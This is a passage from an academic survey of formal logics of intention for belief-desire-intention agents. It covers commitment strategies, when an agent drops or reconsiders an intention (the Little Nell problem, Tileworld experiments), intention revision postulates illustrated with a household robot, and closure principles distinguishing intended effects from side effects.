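| Strategy | Release condition *R* | The agent keeps the intention until |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Bel φ | She believes that she has succeeded |
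| Single-minded | Bel φ ∨ ¬Bel(optional F φ) | She believes that she has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is an option |
| Open-minded | Bel φ ∨ ¬Goal(optional F φ) | She believes that she has succeeded, or success is no longer among her goals |

Rao and Georgeff then prove when each kind of agent will come to believe that she has succeeded. For a blindly committed agent, the intention is enough:

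Intend(inevitable F φ) → inevitable F Bel φ

On every branch, the agent either keeps the intention forever or comes to believe φ. The axiom against infinite deferral excludes keeping it forever, so she comes to believe φ. A single-minded agent also comes to believe φ if she keeps believing that φ is an option until she believes she has achieved it. An open-minded agent does so if she keeps φ among her goals until then. If the agents are competent, meaning that all their beliefs are true, they also achieve φ. Rao and Georgeff admit that competence is a demanding requirement for beliefs about the future, and suggest requiring it only for beliefs about the present or about basic actions.

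They also point out that the theorem's proof never uses the axiom linking intention to action, which is a weakness. If the traveller is blindly committed, she will come to believe she has crossed even if she does nothing to get across. This is because the theorem excludes every future in which she gives up or goes on intending forever, leaving only those in which she believes she has succeeded. Singh's objection about Kohl and Mount Everest applies here too. A single-minded or open-minded agent also cannot make the extra condition true, since it depends on what she will later learn or want.

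Rao and Georgeff therefore add a theorem about an agent who does only what she intends. It requires her to intend some basic action at every moment and to preserve her beliefs as she acts, so that if she believes something will hold after an action, she still believes it once she has acted. (Their formula requires this on at least one branch, but a conclusion about every branch needs it on all of them.) A single-minded agent of this kind inevitably comes to believe that she has succeeded. They consider the condition on beliefs reasonable "in a world free of surprises". The theorem therefore does not cover a traveller who learns at the quay that the company has cancelled the ferry, which is when she most needs a rule.

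### When an agent must drop an intention

A commitment strategy forbids an agent to drop an intention before a release condition is true. After that, she may drop the intention, but the strategy does not require her to. Any requirement to drop it comes from the rules that keep her attitudes consistent with one another.

In Cohen and Levesque's theory, the traveller may drop her persistent goal once she believes that she will never cross. Their other assumptions imply that she must:

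1. She believes that φ will never be true, so Bel G ¬φ.
2. By realism she chooses whatever she believes, so Goal G ¬φ.
3. If she also chose that φ come true later, then in every chosen world φ would be true at some moment and also at no moment.
4. There is at least one chosen world, and no world can be like that, so she does not choose that φ come true later.

If she loses the choice, she also loses the persistent goal and any intention to bring φ about. The definition of an achievement goal also forces her to drop it once she believes she has succeeded. The relevance condition allows her to drop the goal but doesn't force her to. If she is going to the island only to see a friend and hears that the friend is away, she may drop the goal. But the ferry is still running, and nothing in the theory prevents her from choosing to take it anyway.

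In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the two compatibility axioms do the same work as realism:

1. She intends φ, so every branch of every intention world includes a crossing.
2. Every tree has at least one branch, so she also intends that crossing be optional.
3. By goal-intention compatibility, that option is among her goals.
4. By belief-goal compatibility, she believes that she has the option.

An agent who does not believe that φ is an option therefore does not intend φ. The derivation uses no commitment strategy, so it covers even blindly committed agents. For example, a blindly committed traveller cannot read that her ferry is cancelled, stop believing that crossing is an option, and still intend to cross. Blind commitment requires her to keep the intention until she believes that she has crossed, but the compatibility axioms allow her to have it only while she believes that crossing is an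 option. She can meet both requirements only if she never loses that belief before she believes that she has crossed.

"Blind" commitment is therefore partly a restriction on what the agent can come to believe. It amounts to single-minded commitment plus a guarantee that she never comes to believe her intention is futile. The theorem needs no extra condition for blindly committed agents because their strategy already contains the one that single-minded agents need. A designer who programs a robot to be blindly committed cannot supply this guarantee, since the robot might read the notice. It would then have to give up its intention, break the compatibility axioms, or refuse to believe what it read.

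Single-minded commitment has a similar unstated consequence for goals. A single-minded agent must keep her intention as long as she believes that success is possible but not yet achieved, and she can intend something only while it is among her goals. She therefore cannot lose interest in crossing while she believes the ferry is still running.

Rao and Georgeff are more lenient than Cohen and Levesque only in how they treat an intention that has succeeded. Because "eventually" includes the present, a traveller who knows she has reached the island may still intend that she eventually cross. She has to drop this intention at some point, but the axioms do not specify when.

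### The moment of doubt

When the traveller first hears the rumour, the company has already decided, but she does not know its decision. The ferry sails in some of her belief worlds but not in others.

In Cohen and Levesque's theory, she must keep her goal. She does not believe that she has crossed, and she does not believe that she never will, so she has no ground for dropping it. Realism creates no difficulty, as she can choose only worlds in which the ferry sails. (On Meyer and colleagues' simplified definition, she keeps the persistent goal but no longer has an intention, since she no longer believes that anything she does will get her across.)

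In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the traveller believes that crossing is an option only if every one of her belief worlds has a branch in which she crosses. The worlds in which the ferry does not sail have no such branch, so she does not believe this. The single-minded strategy therefore permits her to drop the intention, and the compatibility axioms require her to. An open-minded traveller must also drop it, because she can no longer have the option as a goal.

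| Rule | She is sure the ferry sails | She doubts it | She learns that it will not sail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal | Must keep | Must keep | May drop by definition; must drop by realism |
| Blind strategy | Must keep | Strategy and compatibility conflict, so this moment cannot arise | Cannot arise |
| Single-minded strategy | Must keep | May drop by the strategy; must drop by compatibility | Has already dropped it |
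| Open-minded strategy | Must keep while crossing is among her goals | Must drop, because compatibility removes the goal as well | Has already dropped it |

Rao and Georgeff equate Cohen and Levesque's "fanatical" agent, whose goal has no relevance condition, with a competent agent who is single-minded. But the two differ when the agent is unsure whether success is possible. The fanatical agent must then keep her goal, because she may give up only when she believes that success is impossible, whereas the single-minded agent may give up as soon as she does not believe that it is possible.

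Neither verdict is entirely convincing. Most people would keep walking after hearing a vague rumour, and would say that they still intended to take the ferry. This favours Cohen and Levesque, and it fits Bratman's view that someone can intend to hit a target while doubting that she will. But Cohen and Levesque's logic also requires the traveller to keep her goal when she is almost certain that the ferry is not running. Neither logic represents how strong a doubt is, so each gives the same verdict for a vague rumour as for a near certainty.

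In Rao and Georgeff's model, whether the traveller must keep her intention also depends on whether the ferry's sailing is still undecided or already settled without her knowing the outcome, though she may be equally worried in both cases. Suppose the captain will decide at the quay. Each belief world could then have one branch on which the ferry sails and another on which it does not. The traveller would believe that crossing was an option, and a single-minded traveller would have to keep her intention.

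An observer who sees her keep walking after the rumour can't be sure she still has the goal of crossing. She does on Cohen and Levesque's account, but on Rao and Georgeff's she may have replaced it with an intention to reach the quay and find out whether the ferry will sail, which she can carry out either way.

### The Little Nell problem

An agent can also drop an intention too soon because she is confident of success. The computer scientist Drew McDermott described this problem in 1982, and *The Little Nell Problem* (Thomason 2016) retells his story. A villain has tied Little Nell to the railway tracks. Dudley Doright learns of this in time and decides to rescue her. Since he expects to succeed, he believes that Nell will be safe. He sees no point in intending something that will happen anyway, so he drops the intention, and the train kills her. By the same reasoning, the traveller would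 stop walking as soon as she felt sure of catching the ferry.

Rao and Georgeff's answer uses their theorem about agents who do only what they intend. Dudley can believe that he will save Nell if he acts on his intentions and keeps his beliefs, and that she may die if he does not. His confidence depends on his carrying on, so it gives him no reason to stop. The commitment strategies support this answer. A single-minded agent may drop an intention when she believes that she has succeeded, but not because she believes that she will succeed.

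Meyer and colleagues locate the solution in branching time. They express Dudley's mistake as follows, where φ is now "Nell is safe", and hold that the formula is not valid:

Intend(inevitable F φ) → inevitable(Intend(inevitable F φ) U Bel(optional F φ))

In words, Dudley keeps the intention until he believes that there is a way for Nell to be safe. With the compatibility axioms, however, the formula is trivially true, because anyone who intends φ already believes that φ is an option. Since the end point of the "until" statement has already arrived, the formula neither requires Dudley to keep the intention nor releases him from a commitment imposed by another rule. He has to keep it because of the commitment strategy.

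Meyer and colleagues also explain that Dudley has no reason to stop, because there may be other branches on which Nell is not safe. Andrew Haas had similarly proposed in 1985 that Dudley's reason for acting is his belief that Nell *might* die. Thomason objects that this would have agents keep too many intentions. Suppose Alex plans to buy beer for the weekend, and then a friend promises to bring some. Alex can reasonably drop his plan, even though the friend might forget. If mere possibilities were reasons to act, an investor would have a reason both to buy and to sell a stock that might rise and might fall.

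Thomason considers Cohen and Levesque's agents too resolute for the same reason, since the rules that keep Dudley on course would also send Alex to the shop. He lists seven grounds for dropping an intention: the agent achieves the goal, finds it impossible, finds a better competing goal, loses the reason for wanting this one, discovers that it would require giving up something more important, stops believing something the intention depended on, or learns that the goal will come about anyway. Thomason credits Cohen and Levesque with only the first two, but their relevance condition adds another. It could allow Alex to drop his goal if he had made it conditional on there being no beer unless he bought it, though he would have needed to think of that condition in advance.

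His own rule is that an agent should abandon an intention if she believes that its goal would be achieved even if she acted on no plan to achieve it. The rule has to exclude every such plan, not just the one she has chosen. Suppose Dudley can reach Nell by either of two routes and has chosen one. If he did not take it, he would take the other and save her anyway, but that is not a reason to drop his intention to save her. To apply the rule, he can look at what he had planned for the morning before he heard about Nell, which was to make breakfast, eat it, wash up and read a novel. If Nell would die while he did all that, he should keep the intention.

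The rule gives no stable answer when Dudley and a colleague each promise to save Nell if the other does not. If both rely on the other's promise, both stay at home, but if each works out that the other will stay at home, both go. Thomason does not count this against the rule, because he thinks common sense has no answer either.

### Keeping the end and recovering other goals

If the traveller wanted the ferry only as a way to reach the island, and a water taxi is waiting at the quay, she should drop the intention to take the ferry and keep the intention to reach the island. Rao and Georgeff allow mixed strategies, such as being single-minded about means and open-minded about ends, but they do not say how an agent moves from a failed means to a new one.

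Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, address this problem for programming languages based on beliefs, desires and intentions. In their example, an agent who wants to quench her thirst goes to buy a can of soda and finds that the shop has only water. In AgentSpeak, a widely cited language of this kind, she may abandon the whole intention as soon as she cannot take the next step. In CANPLAN, a more persistent language, she may wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda. In Sardina and Padgham's revised language, she gives up on soda and buys water. She keeps a list of alternative plans while carrying out the current one, and changes plans only if the current plan is blocked and she can act on an alternative. If there is no alternative, she may wait, since the obstacle may be temporary. She drops a goal when she believes that she has achieved it or that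 it has become impossible.

Sometimes a failure frees the agent to pursue something else she wanted. In *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, Khan and Lespérance (2010) give each goal a priority and allow goals to conflict. The agent starts with all the courses of events compatible with what she knows. She goes through her goals from highest to lowest priority, keeping only the courses that satisfy each one and skipping any goal that would leave no courses. The goals she has not skipped are active and serve as intentions. Skipped goals are inactive, but she keeps them.

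In one example, an agent's goals, in order of priority, are to be rich, to get a PhD, and to be happy. She knows that a PhD is incompatible with both wealth and happiness, so she pursues wealth and happiness. When she goes bankrupt and wealth becomes impossible, the PhD becomes an active goal. Because it ranks above happiness, she has to stop pursuing happiness.

She therefore loses a chosen goal even though she has not achieved it, found it impossible, or decided to drop it. The definitions of a persistent goal and a single-minded commitment both rule this out. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that chosen goals in their account are less persistent than Bratman's intentions, and that an agent may waste effort by working out the best combination at every step.

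Like Cohen and Levesque, they use realism and consistency to prove that an agent never has a chosen goal that she knows to be impossible. Their agent also responds to doubt as Cohen and Levesque's does. If the traveller's second choice for the evening was a play in town, the rumour changes nothing, because a crossing is still possible given what she knows. When she learns that the ferry will not sail, her goal of seeing the play becomes active.

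If the cancellation notice turned out to be wrong, she would need to recover the goal of crossing as well. Khan and Lespérance do not cover this case, since they model knowledge, which cannot be false, and leave belief for later work. Rao and Georgeff's traveller has a similar problem if she drops her intention because of the rumour and then hears that the ferry is sailing after all. She may form the intention again, but their axioms do not require it, and their 1991 theory leaves out how intentions are formed.

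In Khan and Lespérance's model, the traveller who turns away from the quay and walks to the theatre could still have the same goals, in the same order, as when she set out for the harbour. An observer might think that she had changed her mind about what she wanted.

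## When to reconsider an intention and what else must change

The commitment strategies specify which beliefs release an agent from an intention, but they don't account for the time the agent spends checking whether to keep it. A traveller walking to the harbour who stopped at every corner to ask whether the island was still the best place to spend the evening would miss the ferry. A bounded agent may therefore do better to carry out a plan that is no longer the best one available, because the delay from checking would outweigh the benefit of switching.

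Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, separates when an agent should reopen a decision from how it should then revise its other plans. In his example, someone has bought train tickets and booked a hotel for a trip to a Broadway musical when a favourite artist announces a concert in Washington. The person first has to decide whether to consider the concert. If they do, and choose it, they also have to cancel the hotel and sell the tickets.

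### When a change of plan is worth considering

In the design by Bratman and colleagues, an agent finds new options by working out means to ends she already intends and by looking for opportunities and threats when her surroundings change. If an option conflicts with her plans but triggers the override, she weighs it against the intention it conflicts with, which she may still keep. Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* when a conflicting option triggers the override and *bold* when it does not.

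They illustrate the drawbacks of both with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display, assumes the picture tube has burnt out, and brings a replacement.

| What Rosie finds | What she does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| She could repair the old tube, which is slightly better than replacing it | Reconsiders at length, and repairs it | No, the deliberation cost more than it gained |
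| She could repair the old tube, but it is likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, she would have done the same anyway |
| A spare tube of another kind, worse than hers | Carries on without reconsidering | Yes |
| A spare tube slightly better than hers, and easy to compare | Carries on without reconsidering | No |
| A spare tube slightly better than hers, but comparing them would displace important work | Carries on without reconsidering | Yes |

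In both of the last two rows, Rosie installs the worse tube, although she would have chosen the other if she had thought about it. Whether this is sensible or a mistake depends only on how much she would give up by stopping to compare the tubes. An observer who knows all about tubes but not how busy Rosie is cannot tell whether she is making a mistake.

No override can be right in every case, so a designer has to choose which mistakes to risk. If Rosie reconsidered exactly when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change, she would not need to deliberate, because she could adopt whatever triggered the override. Where tubes are expensive, she should probably reconsider whenever she finds an alternative to using one, even though she will sometimes waste time deliberating over an old tube that is about to fail. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust the override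 herself, making it less sensitive if she notices too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive if she notices too many missed opportunities.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Bratman and colleagues did not say what should trigger the override. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, whose work Cariani reviews, tested one answer in a simulated world called Tileworld. An agent moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and pushing tiles into holes. Each hole is worth a certain number of points and disappears once the agent fills it, while new holes appear elsewhere. The grid is an abstract version of an office in which a robot delivers messages.

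One of their deliberation rules estimates the value of a hole *h* by dividing its score by the distances involved:

LV(*h*) = score(*h*) / (dist(*a*, *h*) + Σ 2 · dist(*h*, *tᵢ*))

Here *a* is the agent and the *tᵢ* are the tiles it would use. The tile distances count double, presumably because the agent has to walk out to each tile and push it back. The override compares only the points, and sends a new hole to deliberation if it is worth more than the current target by more than a threshold *v*.

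Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 6 points, 3 steps away, with two tiles lying 1 and 2 steps from the hole. The hole's estimated value is 6/(3 + 2 + 4), or about 0.67. A hole worth 9 points then appears 8 steps away, with two tiles each 3 steps from it, so its estimated value is 9/(8 + 6 + 6), or 0.45. If *v* is 2, the difference of 3 points triggers the override, and the agent deliberates and keeps its original target. If *v* is 4, the agent never considers the new hole. It heads for the first hole in both cases, so an observer who does not know *v* cannot tell whether the agent compared the two holes or never considered the second.

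Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare fixed policies for when an agent reconsiders its plan. Their cautious agent reconsiders at every clock tick, an intermediate one reconsiders after a fixed number of ticks, and the bold one reconsiders only after finishing its current plan. Bratman and colleagues instead use boldness to describe an agent's response to a particular option, and Cariani would rather call Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents stubborn. Kinny and Georgeff varied how quickly the world changed relative to the agent and how long the agent took to plan. They measured effectiveness as the fraction of possible points that an agent scored.

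Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering decisions that were still sound. When the world changed very fast, cautious agents did better. The information available to an agent and the reliability of its actions also affected its performance.

Planning time affects whether frequent reconsideration is worthwhile. Suppose planning takes two ticks, each step takes one, and a hole is ten steps away. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 ticks. A cautious agent, which plans again before every step, needs 30. If the hole is still there, the cautious agent has wasted 18 ticks. But if the hole vanishes after the first step, the bold agent wastes nine more ticks walking to where it was. If planning were instantaneous, the cautious agent would lose nothing by replanning.

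These results support Bratman's claim that an agent can gain by not reconsidering, at least in a simple simulated task. They are weaker evidence about the filter itself, because Kinny and Georgeff's agents reconsider at fixed intervals, regardless of what has happened. As Cariani points out, an agent heading for a valuable hole can ignore a trivial one but should give more thought to a much better one, and an agent that reconsiders only at fixed intervals cannot make that distinction.

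### Choosing when to deliberate

A designer who picks a policy in advance must guess how fast the world will change. Schut and Wooldridge instead let the agent choose its level of commitment at run time. They build on a method by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in which an agent estimates the value of acting and of deliberating at each moment to decide which to do. In Schut and Wooldridge's experiments, an agent that chose at run time outperformed agents with fixed policies.

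Cariani describes a later Tileworld version of the idea. The agent divides its average distance from locations on the board by the number of new holes it estimates have appeared since it last deliberated. It keeps its intention if the result is larger than its distance from the hole it intends to fill. For example, suppose the intended hole is 6 steps away and the average distance is 8. With one estimated new hole, the result is 8 and the agent keeps its intention, but with two the result is 4 and it reconsiders.

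This test takes little computation, but Cariani doubts that it measures what it should, because it ignores how many points the holes are worth and how close the new ones are. He also questions whether the agent is really reasoning about its own reasoning, as Schut and Wooldridge's approach suggests, or just responding to two convenient features of its surroundings. His objection doesn't undermine the experimental result, since a crude test may work well in one task, but there is less reason to expect such a test to work in others.

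Cariani looks for a test that carries over. Comparing points is too narrow, since an agent that only needs two more points to reach its target should take a small hole beside it rather than a large one far away. Comparing how desirable the options are overall would cover this case, but that is what deliberation does, so the override would no longer save any effort. His proposal is to compare options on the separate features that make them desirable, using only those features the agent knows at little or no cost. An option *o* triggers the override if, for some such feature *dᵢ*,

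*dᵢ*(*o*) − *dᵢ*(current intention) > *τᵢ*

Each feature, such as points or distance, has its own threshold, so a hole that is unusually valuable or unusually close would qualify. The agent compares two options only when they belong to the same decision, such as which hole to fill next. Pollack and Ringuette's override is the special case in which points are the only feature.

The proposal has the right structure, but its success depends on the choice of features. Cariani handles the agent that needs two more points by adding reaching the target as a separate feature. Someone has to anticipate that this feature will matter, and the more such features an agent checks, the less it saves. He acknowledges that researchers still need to compare the account with its rivals in simulations.

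An agent can resist reconsidering its intentions without having a policy of doing so. Bratman bases the stability of intentions largely on habits, which are reasonable if an agent with them does well overall. *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions*, a reply to Bratman, argues that stability can also be a by-product of how an agent schedules its thinking. If reasoning takes time, an agent has to put some of it off, and any decision it has not yet reviewed stays in place. When an observer sees someone stick to a plan, the reason may therefore be firm commitment, a high threshold for reconsidering it, or a backlog of other things to think about.

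### Keeping beliefs and intentions in a database

When an agent accepts a new intention or learns a new fact, it has to make its other intentions consistent with the change. In *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009), Yoav Shoham treated this as a database management problem. A planner, or some other reasoner, decides what to do and passes the results to a database of beliefs and intentions, which has to stay consistent as entries arrive. Shoham's proposal was largely informal. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) turned it into a logic.

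The motivating example is a household robot called Bobby. Its owner asks it to buy ingredients at two o'clock and cook at six. At noon her partner tells it to clean the house, which takes three hours, so there is no dinner. Bobby was committed to shopping, but it did not use that commitment to reject or reschedule the cleaning. To do so, it would have needed to consider the times planned for each task.

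An intention in their logic is therefore a pair (*a*, *t*), an action and the moment at which the agent will do it. The agent can intend at most one action for each moment. Beliefs concern a branching tree of possible futures, much as in Rao and Georgeff's logic, but with explicit dates:

- do(*a*)ₜ means that the agent does *a* at *t*.
- pre(*a*)ₜ means that the preconditions of *a* hold at *t*, and post(*a*)ₜ₊₁ means that its results hold at the next moment.
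- □ₜφ means that φ is true in every future that matches the actual course of events up to *t*, and ◇ₜφ means that it is true in at least one.

The database keeps two kinds of belief apart. *Strong beliefs* concern what is possible or inevitable whatever the agent decides to do, such as Bobby's belief that it could buy food now and then cook. *Weak beliefs* are whatever follows from the strong beliefs once the agent adds the assumption that it will do what it intends:

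WB(SB, I) = Cn(SB ∪ {do(*a*)ₜ : (*a*, *t*) ∈ I})

SB is the set of strong beliefs, I is the set of intentions, and Cn(X) is everything that follows from X. If Bobby intends to buy food at time 0, it weakly believes that it will have food at time 1, so it can plan a meal. The distinction between strong and weak beliefs gives another answer to the Little Nell problem. Dudley's belief that Nell will be safe is weak because it depends on his rescuing her. If his planner uses only his strong beliefs, which allow that she may die, it keeps the rescue in the plan.

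### Preconditions as assumptions

In van Zee and colleagues' account, an agent that intends an action weakly believes that the action's results will follow. It need not believe that the preconditions will hold, as long as it does not believe that they will fail. Someone can intend to take tomorrow's train to Paris without having checked that tickets are left, but not if they believe that the train has sold out.

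This is a good description of how people plan, and it lets a bounded agent postpone working out the means. Van Zee and colleagues also notice an odd consequence. The traveller believes she will be in Paris tomorrow, and getting there by train requires a ticket, yet she need not believe that any tickets are left. The logic permits this because it treats a precondition as sufficient, but not necessary, for an action to be possible.

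An agent can satisfy the requirement for each intention separately and still have an impossible plan. Bobby has enough money for food and enough for cleaning equipment, but not for both. The logic therefore includes preconditions for sequences of actions, such as pre(food, equip)₀, which here means that Bobby has enough money at time 0 to buy food and then equipment. Beliefs and intentions are *coherent* if the strong beliefs do not rule out a future in which the preconditions of the whole sequence hold. Where the agent has left a moment free, any action may fill it. If there are only two actions, *a* and *b*, and the agent intends *a* at time 1 and *b* at time 3, the condition is that its strong beliefs be consistent with

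◇₀(pre(*a*, *a*, *b*)₁ ∨ pre(*a*, *b*, *b*)₁)

The number of sequences grows quickly, reaching 100,000 with ten possible actions and five free moments. Bratman and colleagues wanted their filter to take less computation than the deliberation it replaces, whereas van Zee and colleagues do not count the computation needed to check coherence.

Coherence guarantees that the weak beliefs are consistent, but consistent weak beliefs do not guarantee coherence. An agent may believe that the preconditions of its plan fail and still have, somewhere in its tree, a future in which it carries out the plan. (The example that van Zee and colleagues give does not show this. No branch of its tree contains both of Bobby's purchases, so intending both would make its weak beliefs inconsistent too.)

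Under this condition, doubt alone never forces an agent to give up an intention. The ferry traveller who hears a rumour that the ferry will not sail still considers a crossing possible, so her intention stays coherent until she learns that the rumour is true. Cohen and Levesque's theory gives the same result and has the same weakness, since she can keep the intention even when she is almost certain that the ferry will not sail. As a remedy, Van Zee and colleagues suggest that later work could require the probability of being able to carry out the whole plan to exceed some threshold. With a threshold of one half, she could keep walking after a vague rumour and stop after a reliable one.

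### What the agent must give up

When new information arrives, the agent revises its strong beliefs first, without regard to its intentions, so that wanting something to be possible cannot count as evidence that it is. Van Zee and colleagues use established rules for this step, the AGM postulates, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The agent accepts the new information and, if it conflicts with existing beliefs, gives up some of them to restore consistency. The agent then revises its intentions according to five further postulates.

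| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P1 | The resulting intentions are coherent with the agent's beliefs |
| P2 | If the new intention is coherent with those beliefs on its own, the agent adopts it, even if it has to drop every other intention |
| P3 | If the new intention fits with all the old ones, the agent keeps them all |
| P4 | The agent ends up with no intentions except old ones and the new one |
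| P5 | The agent could not have kept any more of these intentions and stayed coherent |

Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cook at time 1, and then adopts a new intention to buy cleaning equipment at time 1. P2 requires Bobby to adopt this intention because it could afford the equipment if it bought nothing else. Bobby must drop the intention to cook because it can intend only one action for time 1, and the intention to buy food because it cannot afford both purchases. Its only remaining intention is to buy the equipment. Its strong beliefs have not changed, but it no longer weakly believes that it will have food at time 1.

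Now suppose that Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 1, believing that it can afford both, and then learns that it cannot afford both. Van Zee and colleagues give Bobby a ranking of the alternatives, from most to least plausible: it can afford both, either but not both, only the cheaper one, or neither. The new fact rules out the first alternative, so Bobby moves to the second and believes that it can buy one or the other.

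The postulates now allow Bobby to keep either intention. Van Zee and colleagues add a rule that goes through the old intentions in order of time and keeps each one that still fits, so Bobby buys food and drops the equipment. This rule is simple, but Bobby would still buy food even if its owner had food in the cupboard and badly needed a mop. Ranking goals by priority, as Khan and Lespérance do, would avoid this problem because Bobby would keep the more important purchase.

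The order in which an agent takes in new facts and intentions can also affect which earlier intentions it keeps. Suppose an agent intends to go to the dentist and then eat out. It learns that it cannot eat after the dentist, and it also decides to see a film at the time it had set aside for the meal. If it takes in both changes at once, it keeps the dentist and replaces the meal with the film. If it takes in the fact first, it has to choose between the dentist and the meal, and it may choose the meal. The film then replaces the meal, and the agent misses the dentist even though it could have gone to both the dentist and the film. An observer who sees it go only to the cinema should not conclude that it never intended to go to the dentist.

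The main result is a representation theorem. An agent's revisions satisfy all the postulates exactly when a plausibility ranking and a selection function can describe them. The ranking orders possible situations by plausibility, given the agent's current beliefs. After each revision, the agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible situations where the new information holds. The selection function picks the intentions that the agent keeps. The ranking covers the future only up to a fixed date, so a single formula can express everything the agent strongly believes.

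An observer can learn from the theorem to look for a ranking and a selection function, but not which ones. The theorem is more informative about beliefs, where it replaces a list of separate rules with one ordering, than about intentions, where the conditions on the selection function restate P1 to P5. Two robots with the same beliefs, intentions and news may both satisfy every postulate, yet one may go home with food and the other with a mop.

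### Robbing a bank to stay coherent

Van Zee and colleagues describe a result they call undesired. Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and adopts an intention to buy equipment at time 2. It cannot afford both, but it has nothing planned for time 1 and could rob a bank then. Since there is a future in which it can make both purchases, its intentions are coherent and the postulates require it to keep both. If robbery is the only way to make both purchases, Bobby now weakly believes that it will rob a bank at time 1, although it does not intend to.

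The case arises because the means are left open. A planner of Bratman's kind would have to work out before time 2 how to pay for the equipment, and could reject the plan after finding out how. The database only checks that some way to pay exists, and does not represent how much the agent would dislike it.

Van Zee and colleagues propose giving Bobby the strong belief that it will never rob a bank. They say it would then reject the new intention, but Bobby can afford the equipment if it doesn't buy food, so their postulate P2 requires it to adopt the new intention and give up buying food. Either way, the robbery disappears. But the proposal records an unwillingness to steal as a belief that no possible future contains a theft, so an observer who inspected the database couldn't tell an honest robot from one that had never had the opportunity to steal. And if Bobby later revised that belief,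 the robbery could return. Their alternative, removing robbery from the list of actions, is safer but requires the designer to think of every unacceptable action in advance.

### How far the logics have come towards working agents

In *BDI Logics for BDI Architectures* (2017), Andreas Herzig and colleagues complained that people who build agents with beliefs, desires and intentions had worked separately from those who devise logics for them, with little benefit to either group. They also found that few of the logics connected intention to planning, action or the revision of beliefs.

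The 2020 logic addresses part of this complaint. It has dated actions with preconditions and results, it builds on the standard theory of belief revision, and a program can in principle decide whether any formula in it is satisfiable. But the planner remains outside the logic, which applies only after the agent has decided to accept whatever arrives. Cariani's more recent work starts from the architecture and formalizes the override, but it doesn't cover the revision of plans. An agent that used both would still need a deliberation procedure, a set of thresholds and a rule for choosing among its old intentions.

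The database view has had one commercial application. Shoham developed his ideas further with Jacob Banks and the behavioural economist Dan Ariely in Timeful, a calendar application that Google acquired in 2015. Van Zee and colleagues quote Shoham's claim of a direct link between his original paper and the company's success. This is some evidence that dated intentions are useful for organising a schedule, but not for the postulates or the theorem, which were completed later.

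The largest gap is the absence of goals, which van Zee and colleagues deliberately left out. With information about goals, an agent could replace an intention instead of just dropping it. They warn that adding goals would give the database part of the planner's job and raise old problems about which facts persist from one moment to the next. Without goals, when Bobby drops the intention to buy food, its database does not record why it was going shopping. An observer who read every entry would still not know whether Bobby should now borrow food from a neighbour or cancel the dinner.

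## Intended effects and foreseen side effects

When Bobby the robot goes shopping, the house gains food, its owner has less money, and the floor stays dirty for another hour. Bobby may have foreseen all three results but intended only to get the food. A result that an agent foresees but does not intend is a side effect. An observer who sees only the trip and its results must infer which results Bobby intended.

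The standard example, which goes back to Cohen and Levesque's 1990 paper, is a visit to the dentist. A patient intends to have her tooth filled and knows that it will hurt, but she does not intend to be in pain. Beddor and Goldstein, in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, discuss a case in which a bomber destroys a munitions factory to reduce the enemy's supplies, knowing that the bombs will also kill the civilians nearby. A terrorist drops the same bombs to kill those civilians. According to the doctrine of double effect, there is an important moral difference between the two, although both foresee the same deaths.

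On Cohen and Levesque's definitions, the patient chooses the pain, just as the traveller chose the bumpy flight, but whether she is committed to it depends, strangely, on what she learns later. If the dentist mentions a new anaesthetic that might work on her, she stops choosing the pain, so it was never a persistent goal. Otherwise, she keeps the goal until the drilling starts, so it was persistent.

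### Four closure principles

A closure principle for intention is a rule that anyone who intends one thing also intends certain others. Some rule of this kind seems right. In Beddor and Goldstein's example, Ana would be irrational if she intended to ski at both Zermatt and Chamonix this winter but did not intend to ski at Chamonix. The difficulty is to allow that inference while blocking the inference from intending the filling to intending the pain.

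*Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) distinguishes four principles. In the table, ⊞φ means that φ is necessarily true, that is, true in every world of the model.

| Closure under | Formula | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Logical entailment | If φ → ψ is a logical truth, then Intend φ → Intend ψ | Police who intend to arrest whoever committed the murder intend there to have been a murder |
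| Necessary entailment | ⊞(φ → ψ) → (Intend φ → Intend ψ) | If fillings always hurt, a patient who intends the filling intends the pain |
| Logical equivalence | If φ ↔ ψ is a logical truth, then Intend φ ↔ Intend ψ | A patient who intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance intends to lose them with a 50% chance |
| Necessary equivalence | ⊞(φ ↔ ψ) → (Intend φ ↔ Intend ψ) | If tax money always goes on ceremonies, a citizen who intends to pay tax intends her tax to go on ceremonies |

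Closure under necessary entailment implies the other three, because logical truths hold in every world and an equivalence is an entailment in both directions. A theory can reject closure under necessary entailment and still keep the two rules about equivalence.

Beddor and Goldstein give two reasons why closure under entailment fails. First, an agent may lack the concepts needed to draw the consequence. William III intended to avoid war with France, which entails avoiding nuclear war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear weapons. Second, the agent may believe that the consequence is outside her control, as the police believe the murder is outside theirs. Neither reason obviously applies to the dentist's patient, who knows that the pain will follow and could avoid it by staying at home.

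### How the theories treat the patient

| Theory | Logical entailment | Necessary entailment | Logical equivalence | Necessary equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Georgeff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Konolige and Pollack | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Beddor and Goldstein, first version | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Beddor and Goldstein, second version | No | No | No | Only between simple sentences |
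| Khaitovich and Özgün | No | No | No | No |

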